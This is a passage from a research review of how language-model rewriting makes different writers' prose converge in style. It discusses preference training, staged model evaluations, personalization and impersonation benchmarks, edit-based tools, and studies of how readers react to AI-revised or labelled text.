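A forum's style can also change because different people are writing, even if no individual writes differently. On the conservative forum, users who first commented after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments.

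A comparison group helps with some of these problems. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) studied petitions on Change.org, which gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. They subtracted the change in Australian petitions from the change in the other three countries, which should cancel out influences common to all four, including ChatGPT. Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%, and the number of people writing petitions stayed about the same.

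This is better evidence that AI caused a change, but the tool drafts a whole petition from a short description rather than rewriting one. It also made the median petition about 50% longer, and Liu and Shu list this experiment among those in which length could distort the similarity score.

Cong and Zhu (2025), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, looked for rewriting more directly by training classifiers on arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT and on GPT-3.5's revisions of them, then applying the classifiers to later abstracts. They estimated that by the end of 2023 authors had used GPT to revise about 22% of abstracts in computer science and 3.5% in mathematics. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing*, found the same pattern in 823,798 arXiv abstracts, where style changed most in computer science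 and hardly at all in mathematics.

Cong and Zhu also report that authors who used GPT moved towards its style, while others changed little. This finding is partly circular, because they identified GPT users by their writing style. An abstract that GPT wrote from notes could also look like one it had revised.

People may also pick up AI wording without using AI to write. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in 737,083 hours of podcasts after its release. In an experiment in the same paper, people who had chatted briefly with an AI used its words in their later speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted speech, but cautions that many may already have been growing more common and that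 nobody knows how people would have spoken without language models.

Some evidence connects the published trend with rewriting. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* describes a study by Mak and Walasek of 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025. The reports' vocabulary, formality and emotional tone shifted after ChatGPT's release, and GPT's rewrites of older reports reproduced several of those shifts. This makes rewriting a plausible cause, although generating reports from scratch might cause similar shifts. To measure how much rewriting contributes, researchers would need the writers' drafts as well as the finished texts, for example from software that saves both.

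## Why rewritten prose converges, and tests of ways to keep a writer's voice

There are four common explanations for why language models pull different writers towards the same style. Models learn from huge collections of text, so they may favour the most likely wording. Developers then train them on people's preferences, which may reward one kind of prose. A request to "improve" a draft doesn't specify what counts as an improvement. The model usually has only the draft, so it can't tell the writer's habits from mistakes.

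All four may be partly true, but they call for different remedies. Samples of someone's writing should help a model that lacks information about the writer, but may do little if training has already pushed the model strongly towards one style.

### Predicting likely text

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next word in existing text. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that this prediction favours likely wording, smooths over outliers and reinforces dominant styles.

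Predicting words does not by itself remove variety. A model predicts best when its probabilities match how often people use each form. If people write "can't" in 60% of the places where "cannot" would also fit, the best estimate is 60%, and a program that draws words at random according to that estimate will also write "can't" 60% of the time. The variety disappears only if the program always picks the most likely word, which turns 60% into 100%. A good predictor also uses the text so far, so after a page full of "can't" it should give "can't" a higher probability.

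Base models seem to vary their style well. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared human and machine-written texts on several dimensions of style, and a base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall. GPT-3.5 did very well when it continued a text at temperature 1, but it came second to last at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word.

Temperature made little difference in van Nuenen's rewriting experiment, which used finished chat models. Their probabilities may already have been concentrated on a few wordings before the program picked any. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that points the same way. After preference training, 40 to 79% of the questions in a standard test of truthfulness produced answers that all meant the same thing, and Liu traced this to the model's learned probabilities,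 not to the way words are picked. (For factual questions, of course, giving the same answer every time may be a good thing.)

Base models have biases of their own, though. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) studied which images models choose for metaphors. Training a base model on the format of an answer, without any creative examples, brought out favourite images that it presumably already had. Further training could strongly amplify such a preference but, under the same conditions, couldn't create one. An image's frequency in the original training text did not by itself predict whether it became a favourite, so the wording a model is likely to produce isn't simply the wording that most people use.

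### Learning from shared preferences

Developers turn a base model into a chat assistant in stages. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. In preference training, raters then compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model so that the kind of answer raters prefer becomes more likely. They also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. In theory, the best balance between the two aims is

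new chance = earlier chance × exp(reward / β) / Z

The reward represents how much raters like a wording. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β allows large changes. Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model is rewriting drafts by Nora and Sam and is choosing between a formal and a casual wording. Nora's draft makes the formal wording 60% likely, and Sam's makes it 30% likely. Raters prefer the formal wording, which gives it a reward advantage of 1, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the chance of the formal wording by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, before rescaling. For Nora, the formal wording gets a weight of 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43 and the casual one 0.4, so the formal wording becomes 4.43 / (4.43 + 0.4) = 92% likely. For Sam, the weights are 2.22 and 0.7, so the formal wording becomes 76% likely.

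| Chance of the formal wording before (Nora, Sam) | β | Chance after (Nora, Sam) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30% | 0.5 | 92%, 76% | 30 → 16 |
| 60%, 30% | 0.25 | 99%, 96% | 30 → 3 |
| 5%, 2% | 0.5 | 28%, 13% | 3 → 15 |

Both writers become more formal, and the gap between them roughly halves. An analyst would need about twice as many examples of this choice to tell their rewrites apart. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.25), the gap almost disappears.

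In the last row, however, the gap grows. When β is 0.5, a reward advantage of 1 brings writers closer together only if the formal wording was already more than about 27% likely. Preference training therefore shifts everyone in the same direction, but it needn't narrow the gap on every marker. The example also assumes that Nora and Sam share one reward. If the reward reflected what each of them wanted, the model could leave Sam's casual wording alone.

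Raters do seem to share a liking for familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier work that named this "typicality bias" and blamed it for part of the narrowing. However, a model usually learns from raters indirectly. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict the raters' choices, and it can exaggerate their preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined how far preference models rely on surface features of an answer. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. So the models favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disliked, and some of what looks like shared human taste may come from the training instead.

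Comparing whole answers also hides what a rater liked. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) give the example of two paragraphs about a daughter and father at a Japanese restaurant, one plain and one full of clinking chopsticks and twinkling eyes. A rater who prefers one might be responding to the length, the detail, the rhythm or a single phrase, but the training data would record only which paragraph they chose. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest having people edit a response instead, because the edits show what they wanted changed.

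### The same model at four stages of training

Testing one model after each training stage is the best way to find out which stage narrows style. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Narrative Flattening* with OLMo 32B, an open model whose developers released the intermediate versions. The researchers gave each version the first 40 to 90% of 3,023 short stories from The New Yorker and compared its continuations with the real ones.

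| Version | Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | Distance from human style |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.03 | 0.25 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| After preference training | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| After further training on tasks with checkable answers | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' did. That much variation isn't a goal, since erratic writing also varies. Variation fell most during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. But the base model received only the raw story, while the later versions also received an instruction in a chat format, so the different prompt may explain part of the drop.

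Preference training then cut the remaining variation by about two fifths, with no such change in the prompt. It also caused most of the increase in repetition. Across several continuations of the same opening, Li and colleagues found 83% of the base model's variation after supervised fine-tuning and around 40% after preference training.

Li and colleagues also used two collections of less literary fiction, one from writing workshops and the other from a website where anyone can publish. On their measure, the human collections differed from each other in style by up to 0.61, while the fully trained model's continuations differed from one collection to another by at most 0.01. Although the model was given at least two fifths of each story, it continued New Yorker stories in much the same style as amateur ones.

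In this experiment, models continued stories, which gives them more freedom than rewriting does. Li and colleagues also compared base and finished versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and found that style was compressed less uniformly in those models. They don't claim to know which part of the training data was responsible.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that instruction tuning doesn't make the problem worse. It compared four small base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found no statistically significant increase in stylistic divergence. But the measured divergence rose by 138%, 174% and 1,194% in three of the pairs and fell by 14% in the fourth, and results this scattered can't rule out a large effect.

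### Vague requests and unknown writers

If vague requests were the main problem, more precise ones should solve it. Some evidence supports this, since Malik and Awan's counting classifier recognised bloggers much better after a grammar correction than after a full rewrite.

Van Nuenen found that asking for a "rewrite" changed the stories as much as asking to "improve" them did, so the word "improve" isn't the cause. Vagueness could still be the cause, because "rewrite" is just as vague. The request to preserve the author's voice was a little more specific, and it removed about a third of the effect. The pattern of changes was similar whether the prompt was in the user's message or in the system message, which developers use for standing instructions.

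The vagueness of the request also can't explain the direction of the changes. "Improve" could equally mean shorter sentences and plainer words, yet all three models in van Nuenen's study used longer words and more commas. When a request is open, the result depends on the model's defaults, which come from training.

The fourth explanation is that the model lacks information about the writer. This seems plausible because a single draft is weak evidence of anyone's habits. Someone who writes "gonna" in one email may always write it, or may write it only to friends. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that models lack inherent information about what needs improving, how much to edit, and how to suit a particular writer's style.

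Not knowing a writer's habits can explain why a model picks a bad replacement when something has to change, but not why it changes a "can't" that was fine. The draft also contains clues to those habits, and models can use them. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) reports that Blevins and others found that language models adapt strongly to the other speaker's style when they complete human dialogues, and that instruction-tuned models do so less. Some of the failure to follow a writer's style may therefore come from training. The same paper cites a finding that chat models in everyday use adapt too much to their users, so this isn't settled.

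### Whether clarity has to cost style

The loss is arguably unavoidable, because clear prose follows conventions that readers know, and texts that follow the same conventions are more alike. A writer who loves rare words, for example, can't keep them all in a leaflet for people who don't know them.

The argument works for only some edits. The useful test is whether any intended reader would understand more after the edit. The first example below comes from Google's comprehension trial, and the others come from the break-up story in van Nuenen's experiment.

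| Draft | Rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "diffuse interstitial fibrosis" | "widespread scarring" | Removes an obstacle for most patients |
| "stayed friends" | "stayed close" | Avoids repeating "friends", which nobody would have misread |
| "We'd been" | "We had been" | Replaces a habit |
| One long sentence about the break-up | Three sentences | Makes the events easier to follow and removes the breathlessness |

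Only the last edit involves a conflict between clarity and voice, because the same feature slows readers down and shows them how the writer feels. The patient loses nothing by reading "scarring". The change to "We had been" doesn't help any reader, and much of what the rewriting experiments measured looks similar. Using the 50 most common words less often, or adding dashes, probably wouldn't help anyone understand a story about a break-up. But the experiments didn't sort edits by whether they helped readers, so the share that was avoidable is unknown.

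The differences between models also suggest that much of the change wasn't needed for clarity. With the same prompt and stories, Gemini changed the style more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did. If clarity required a fixed loss of style, the two models should have changed it by similar amounts, unless Gemini's versions were much clearer. Nobody tested whether they were, so the comparison is only suggestive until readers answer comprehension questions on both sets of rewrites.

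Li and colleagues reject the defence that the models remove excess as good editors do. One reason is that professional editors helped produce the New Yorker stories, and the trained model moved further from those than from the amateur fiction. The collection covers 1945 to 2019, but one magazine's taste is still a narrow standard for good editing. The stories do show that professional editing can leave writers much more varied than the models do.

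A mathematical model by Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, shows how the outcome depends on whether everyone uses the same assistant. They describe each writer's style as a set of probabilities and let it drift towards

(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style

where λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. If Nora prefers the formal wording 60% of the time, Sam 30%, and a shared assistant uses it 90% of the time, then with λ at 0.5 Nora ends up at 75% and Sam at 60%. The gap halves, as in the preference-training example, but here the writers themselves have changed. Some difference survives unless both conform completely. If each writer has a personal assistant that also learns from that writer's text, more than one stable style can persist.

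Thejaswi and colleagues add that writers may conform more than is good for everyone, because each writer benefits from sounding clear and fluent while all readers lose variety. This could explain why sensible individual choices lead to dull prose. But the account assumes that conforming brings clarity, so it can't show whether clarity requires conforming, and the only data are simulated.

### Giving the model samples of the writer's work

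*PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, August 2026) tested whether a model keeps a writer's voice better when given the information it lacks about the writer's style. The model, Qwen 3 32B, received neutral summaries of five posts by each of 50 bloggers and wrote a new post from each summary. Three methods added information about the blogger's style, and one added nothing.

Sawant used LUAR, the author-identifying network from the recognition tests, to compare the results with the blogger's real posts. A separate language model judged whether the same person could have written both texts.

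| What the model received besides the summary | Similarity to the blogger (LUAR) | Judged to be the same author |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.484 | 22% |
| Five of the blogger's posts | 0.508 | 31% |
| A description of the blogger's style | 0.502 | 29% |
| The blogger's posts, other people's posts to avoid, and style statistics | 0.494 | 36% |
| *For comparison: real posts by a different blogger* | 0.626 | 7% |
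| *For comparison: real posts by the same blogger* | 0.756 | 30% |

By LUAR's measure, all the generated posts were less like the blogger's own writing than a random stranger's posts were, and five samples raised the score by only 0.024. A second model, GLM-4 32B, had a slightly higher best score (0.576), but this was also below the stranger's score.

The samples did make Qwen write differently for each blogger, but within a range of styles that was still recognisably its own. When Sawant compared generated posts only with one another, LUAR scored a pair imitating the same blogger higher than a pair imitating different bloggers 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 63% when one text in each pair was real.

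LUAR may simply give machine-written text low scores. Sawant (2026) responds to this objection in a workshop version of the paper, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, by arguing that LUAR can tell the imitated bloggers apart, which a mere machine detector couldn't do. That shows LUAR picks up the target's style, but it doesn't rule out that the machine's general style also affects the score. A simpler measure, which compares the rates of 60 function words, gives a much more favorable result. Generated posts scored between 0.741 and 0.761, about the same as the blogger's own posts (0.742) and above other people's (0.695). Sawant thinks this is because the model uses function words at average rates, which are fairly close to everybody's. The finding that generated posts resemble the blogger's writing less than a stranger's posts do therefore holds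 for LUAR's measure and shouldn't be taken as a general fact.

The judging model is even less reliable. It accepted 36% of the posts generated with the last method but only 30% of the blogger's real ones. Chatbots may therefore be unreliable when people ask them whether a text sounds like their own writing.

PersonalBench also isn't a test of rewriting, because the model was never given a draft. One of Sawant's side experiments comes closer, replacing the summary in the prompt with the first sentence of the blogger's real post. The judge accepted 50% of the resulting posts, even though the prompt included no samples or style instructions. Some of that may come from the model reusing the sentence, but the result suggests that a few of the writer's own words can help a model match their style more than a long description of it.

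### Imitating an author

Forensic researchers have tested a harder task, making a model write like someone else. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (March 2026), Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite one person's text in another's style, using samples of the target's emails, text messages or tweets. The prompts ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans, voted on them, wrote five versions and voted again.

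Zeng and Nini then applied six methods that forensic analysts use or might use to check authorship. These mostly rejected the imitations, and the elaborate prompts did no better than the simple one. On the emails, LUAR was better at rejecting GPT-4o's imitations than at rejecting real texts by other people, probably because GPT-4o varied its vocabulary too much. People repeat favourite words and phrases, which helps identify them. Van Nuenen's rewrites also had more varied vocabulary than the drafts.

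Zeng and Nini also describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who killed his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but in different grammatical positions, and linguists spotted the difference. A model prompted with "this writer likes semicolons" could make the same mistake.

Newer models don't do much better. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, published in November 2026, Gupta and Ishihara gave six models three product reviews by each of 100 Amazon reviewers and asked them to imitate each person in a review of a different kind of product. They counted an imitation as successful if, as measured by LUAR, it was at least as close to the person's own writing as two texts by one author usually are. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, Grok 4.1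 Fast 1.5%, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never.

Gemini succeeded largely by copying. With the simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the samples, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me", while reviews by the same person shared only 58. Telling Gemini not to copy only reduced its total to 690. The reviewers were also the 100 most consistent of 2,144, and most of the models came closer to reviewers whose samples resembled one another. Someone whose writing varies from day to day would probably be harder to imitate.

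Copied sentences can expose an impersonator to an analyst, but someone who wants a draft improved wants most of their sentences kept. Keeping them preserves the writer's style without imitation, which is much easier than recreating it. This is a good reason to avoid methods that regenerate the whole text.

### Fine-tuning on one writer's texts

Fine-tuning on a writer's own texts changes the model's probabilities directly instead of adding an instruction to the prompt. Sawant expects closing the gap to require something like this, but PersonalBench didn't test it. Gupta and Ishihara cite two 2024 papers, by Tan and others and by Zhang and others, as evidence that fine-tuning a model for each author is effective for personalised text generation.

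This is encouraging, but writing a new text in someone's style is a different task from improving a draft while keeping its style. Learning a style may also take a lot of text. Each blogger in PersonalBench had at least 200 posts available for training, or roughly 40,000 words at the collection's average post length, and many people have written that much only in emails. A model trained on those emails might make their essays sound like emails. It would also help anyone who wanted to impersonate them.

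Other researchers change the training to make a model's output more varied in general. Li and colleagues mention one method that rewards rare but good answers and another that rewards answers for differing from the rest. These methods could make rewrites less alike, but they wouldn't necessarily preserve each writer's voice, since a model could score well on variety by giving each writer a different style at random.

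### Edits that a writer can refuse

The remaining approach is to have the model propose separate changes to the draft. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, April 2026) describes a small Llama model trained to do this with abusive, careless or hard-to-follow arguments from online discussions. For each change, the model gives a piece of text and its replacement, and the writer can accept or reject the change without breaking the rest of the sentence.

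During training, the model received a score for each set of edits:

score = α × appropriateness of the edited argument + (1 − α) × share of human-like edits

where α sets the balance between the two. An edit counted as human-like only if it passed three automatic checks. It had to keep the sentence's meaning about as well as nearly all human edits do, leave the sentence fluent, and follow a typical human pattern of deletions and additions. The checks relied on 172,692 human edits to Wikipedia, Wikinews and research papers.

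After training, 67% of the model's edits passed all three checks, up from 54%. GPT-5 reached 62% with the same instructions and no special training. Earlier systems that rewrote the whole argument reached between 11% and 48%. For edits meant to fix unclear meaning, the trained model reached 76%, the untrained model 62%, and one of the rewriting systems 13%.

Human raters saw less of a difference, giving the trained model's edits 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness and the untrained model's 4.42. The trained model had also been trained on the automatic checks, so its scores on them are probably inflated. "Human-like" here means like the edits of a Wikipedia editor, who has no reason to protect anyone's voice. Ziegenbein and colleagues didn't test whether the edited arguments still sounded like the people who wrote them.

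One round of editing made only 42% of the arguments appropriate, so the researchers ran the model on its own output until the figure stopped rising. This took 11 rounds and added 24 percentage points. The share of individual edits that kept the meaning of their sentence fell by only 7 points over those rounds. But many small, acceptable changes added up to a different text, and the similarity between the whole argument and the original fell by 0.24 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

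Raters still ranked the version after 11 rounds first in 82% of cases and the version after one round first in 9%. They were judging overall quality and had no attachment to the original. A model trained on preferences like these would learn to edit heavily.

Small edits could also add up to a loss of the writer's voice even if the writer reviews each one. A writer is unlikely to reject the removal of a single "of", but a hundred such edits would change the word frequencies that help identify the writer. Röttger and colleagues' participants left most of the AI's paragraphs unedited, so some people would presumably click "accept all" too.

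Even accepting every suggested edit might do less damage than a full rewrite. In Wang and Spitz's comparison, accepting every suggestion from Grammarly kept far more of a draft's vocabulary than any language model's rewrite. Chakrabarty and colleagues also describe InkSync, an editor in which a language model suggests individual changes and warns the writer about new facts to verify. Its developers found that people edited more accurately and efficiently with it than with an ordinary chat window. No experiment seems to have given writers the same suggestions either as a finished text or as separate edits, and then measured both how well readers understand the result and whether a classifier can still identify the writer.

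## How readers, authors and editors weigh voice against clarity

Readers normally see only the finished version of a text, so they don't know which phrases a language model has removed. When researchers showed people drafts and rewrites by strangers without revealing which was which, the readers mostly preferred the rewrites or rated both about equally.

### What readers prefer when they don't know

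Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, asked GPT-3.5 to improve passages from computational linguistics papers. They used prompts that colleagues and students had reported using, such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 of the originals with their rewrites, and two of them judged each pair. In the table, 0 means no preference and 2 would mean that every judgment strongly favored the rewrite.

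| Quality | Average preference for the rewrite | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.10 |

Authenticity here means that readers feel connected to the author and find the author genuine, so it is the closest measure of voice. The experts slightly preferred the rewrites even on authenticity, though some clearly favoured the originals. Introductions to technical papers may not have much voice to lose. GPT-3.5 also often removed references, which makes a passage smoother to read but harder to check.

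Overall, readers rated AI-revised LinkedIn posts about as trustworthy and transparent as the originals. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open-weight model, Gemma 3 4B, revise each of six posts from before 2020 with four prompts. The 214 participants each rated one original and three revised posts on a scale from 1 to 5. The revised posts scored 0.02 points higher on trustworthiness and 0.01 higher on transparency, and the confidence intervals rule out a difference of much more than a tenth of a point.

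The choice of prompt mattered more than whether AI had revised the post. One prompt asked the model to add an idea that the original didn't contain. Readers had no way of knowing that the idea wasn't the author's, and they rated these posts about 0.23 points more trustworthy than posts revised with "Refine this post."

Readers also draw conclusions about the writer. When Röttger and colleagues had British readers rate political paragraphs, AI assistance raised clarity scores by 9.5 points out of 100 and informativeness scores by 23.4. It also multiplied the odds of a higher rating for the writer's education by 5.3, and the odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker by 4.1. These figures combine the effects of rewriting and drafting, and drafting had the larger effect.

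The new impressions affected how readers treated the authors. In a follow-up experiment, 802 people received 20 pence in each of four rounds and could pass some of it to the author of a paragraph. The researchers told them that the author would get triple whatever they passed on and could send some back. Readers passed on 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49 pence for paragraphs where AI had changed readers' impressions a lot, and 0.58 pence where it had changed them little. AI assistance can't have made the authors more honest, so readers passed on more because of the prose.

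### Whether readers can notice a lost voice

Joos and colleagues also asked participants whether a person had written each post without AI. Participants had some ability to tell. They judged 43% of the AI-altered posts to involve AI, compared with 22% of the originals, and people who couldn't tell the difference would have suspected both kinds equally often. Joos and colleagues conclude that readers can't detect AI alteration, as only 49.1% of the answers were correct. But participants tended to assume human authorship when in doubt, which lowered their score because three quarters of the posts were AI-altered.

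Experience with language models seems to help people recognise AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people recognised AI-written self-presentations only 50 to 52% of the time, while people who used language models daily for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Other readers may rely on misleading signs. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and found the human-written one easier to read only about 30% of the time, but they tended to assume that a person had written the more readable one.

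A reader can suspect that a text was written with AI without knowing the author's style, but needs to know that style to notice that it's gone. In a very small test in *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), 15 people read a Twitter conversation and chose which of two replies sounded more like the original speaker. A model's reply did nearly as well as the real one when the model had been given the conversation in its original wording, but much worse when it had been given only a paraphrase without the informal style. These readers could compare each reply with the speaker's own words, which someone reading a stranger's polished email can't do.

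Training in literature matters too. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 judgments from 28 readers with a graduate education in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education. When models imitated an author's style from a prompt alone, the trained readers chose the human text as more faithful to the style by odds of about six to one, while the general readers had no preference. The trained readers also agreed with one another fairly well (κ = 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the general readers hardly agreed (κ = 0.10). As the title indicates, the result was different for models trained on copyrighted books.

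A blind test with strangers can show that a rewrite is pleasant to read, but it can't reliably show whether the writer's friends or regular readers would miss anything from the original.

### What a disclosure label changes

Readers' opinion of a text can fall when they learn that AI was involved, even if the wording is identical. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. People rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped a person write it, apparently because it seemed less authentic. Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, reports an average drop of 6.2%.

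A smaller experiment found no reliable penalty for an AI label. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories by Claude, with a label naming a human author, a label naming Claude, or no label. Ratings averaged 4.72 out of 7 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none. The average with the AI label was about 4% lower than with the human label. That is close to the drop in the larger set of experiments, but a sample of 254 is too small to detect a gap of that size reliably.

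The labels had a much larger effect on how much work readers thought went into the story. Readers typically estimated the writing time at 148 minutes with the human label, 75 with no label and 6 with the AI label. Those who thought a story took longer to write also enjoyed it more (r = 0.29), although enjoying a story may make people assume that someone worked hard on it.

Effort and sincerity matter most when the text is part of a relationship. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025), 261 people in Japan read texts such as thank-you letters, diary entries and encyclopedia articles. They rated the supposed author, learned that AI had "generated or edited" between 0 and 100% of the text, and rated the author again. The higher the percentage, the more the ratings fell. Scores for caring and likability fell about half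 a point more per question, on a 7-point scale, for letters and emails than for factual texts. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology after learning that AI had contributed just 10% of it. However, scores for diary entries and other personal reflections didn't fall significantly more than those for factual texts.

Rating the same text twice makes an experiment's purpose fairly obvious, which may have exaggerated these drops. "Generated or edited" is also vague, since it could mean that AI corrected the punctuation or that it came up with the apology. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) separated types of help and found that ratings of essays and stories fell especially when AI had generated new content. Disclosing that AI corrected the grammar therefore probably lowers ratings less than disclosing that it drafted a paragraph.

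Authors who disclose AI help may lose trust they would have kept by staying silent, because readers often don't notice a rewrite by themselves. Authors who never used AI can also lose trust if their work is labeled as AI-assisted. Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and others in which readers trusted Airbnb hosts less if a label claimed that the hosts had used an AI writing assistant, even though people had written all of the profiles without one.

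### What authors accept and refuse

Röttger and colleagues asked their 1,501 writers how acceptable they would find various effects of AI on their writing. The table compares the writers' answers, on a scale up to 100, with the effects found in readers' ratings.

| Effect of AI assistance | Acceptability to writers | Change in readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer writing | 80.8 | +9.5 |
| More informative writing | 72.5 | +23.4 |
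| More relevant writing | 71.7 | +8.7 |
| Political opinion seems more extreme | 35.0 | +4.5 |

Writers generally welcomed AI help with the quality of their writing. They disliked the idea that AI might change how readers saw their opinions, emotions or background, but most still chose the AI-assisted version over their own.

It may be hard to give writers only the effects they want. In a later experiment, when models wrote paragraphs from writers' lists of reasons, the writers' opinions seemed 7.4 points more extreme. Telling the models to preserve the writer's position reduced this to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Röttger and colleagues then had the model write several versions, used two other models to predict how extreme each version and the writer's own text would seem, and picked the version whose prediction was closest to that for the writer's text.

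That cut the exaggeration by more than half, to 3.4 points. But the gains in clarity and apparent confidence also shrank by about 27%, and writers preferred the AI's paragraph in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Readers tend to see confident, clear writers as more extreme, so it is hard to change one impression without changing the others. These paragraphs were drafts, however, and a light edit of a finished text might not have the same trade-off.

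### Editing a text to seem more human

Authors who fear being suspected of using AI have a reason to change their style, whether or not they use it. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Mezeklieva (2026) tested how long people can keep making a text seem more human. GPT-5.2 wrote 21 news articles of about 200 words. For each article, one participant edited the text to read more convincingly as human writing, a second edited the result, and so on for five rounds. Participants were asked to imagine a professor as the judge.

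The experiment also simulated models that learn from people's attempts to sound different. After each round, GPT-5.2 imitated the participant's edits in two other articles, which the next participant saw as examples of current AI style.

Every article went through all five rounds, although Mezeklieva would have stopped early if two participants in a row had thought they had failed. Of the 105 participants, 100 believed they had made the text seem more human, and three of the other five hadn't changed anything. No outside reader checked these judgments, and people who have just spent 20 minutes on a text may be inclined to think it has improved.

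Participants gave many different reasons for their edits. One explained a change with "because AI's don't make simple typos like this", and another considered overly perfect punctuation a giveaway. Their reasons didn't change in a consistent direction, but their lexical diversity (MTLD) fell by about 10 words per round. Sentence complexity stayed the same, and a small rise in errors may have been chance.

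Mezeklieva sees the narrower vocabulary as simplification, and contrasts it with the slang that groups often invent to set themselves apart. Participants may instead have been undoing the varied vocabulary typical of AI prose. In van Nuenen's experiment, models raised MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, by about half when they improved personal stories.

The thesis also concludes that the articles became more alike, but the evidence for this is weak. Mezeklieva joined all the articles from each round and calculated MTLD for the combined text. Because MTLD restarts its count after each stretch of words, the result is mostly an average of the articles' separate scores and is little evidence of whether they resemble one another.

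Other experiments suggest that such efforts have limited success with outside readers. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared documents by writers who had and hadn't seen a warning about AI detection. They picked the warned writer's document as the human one in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. Asking a model to make text sound human may work even less well. When Joos and colleagues told models to make a post "not sound like AI", readers suspected AI in 44.6% of cases, compared with 38.7% for posts that the models had only refined.

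### What editors can know and what their rules can protect

Joos and colleagues distinguish four degrees of AI involvement. A model can help with ideas before the writing begins, change the form of a finished draft, add content to it, or generate most of a text from a short request. Correction and polishing both count as changes of form, so an editor who wants to protect an author's style needs a finer scale.

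Leaving disclosure to authors' judgment would probably give readers less information than they want. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), people considered imaginary cases of AI-assisted writing, and those taking the reader's point of view were more likely than those taking the writer's to think disclosure necessary. People also thought disclosure more necessary when the writer had copied the AI's contribution directly or could not easily have replaced it. When the writer had used AI with little deliberate intent, readers became more likely to think disclosure necessary and writers less likely.

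What a rule on AI rewriting should cover depends on what the publisher has to protect. The following is reasoning, not a research finding. A scientific journal needs an author who can answer for every claim, so it has good reason to ask about added content and altered conclusions, and less reason to ask about punctuation. A newsroom must also protect other people's words. If a model tidies a quotation, readers will think the speaker said something they never said, even if the reporter discloses that AI edited the article. A fiction publisher is buying the prose itself, so restyling matters even when the plot stays the same. Having the author approve each change would protect a novel better than a general note about AI assistance.

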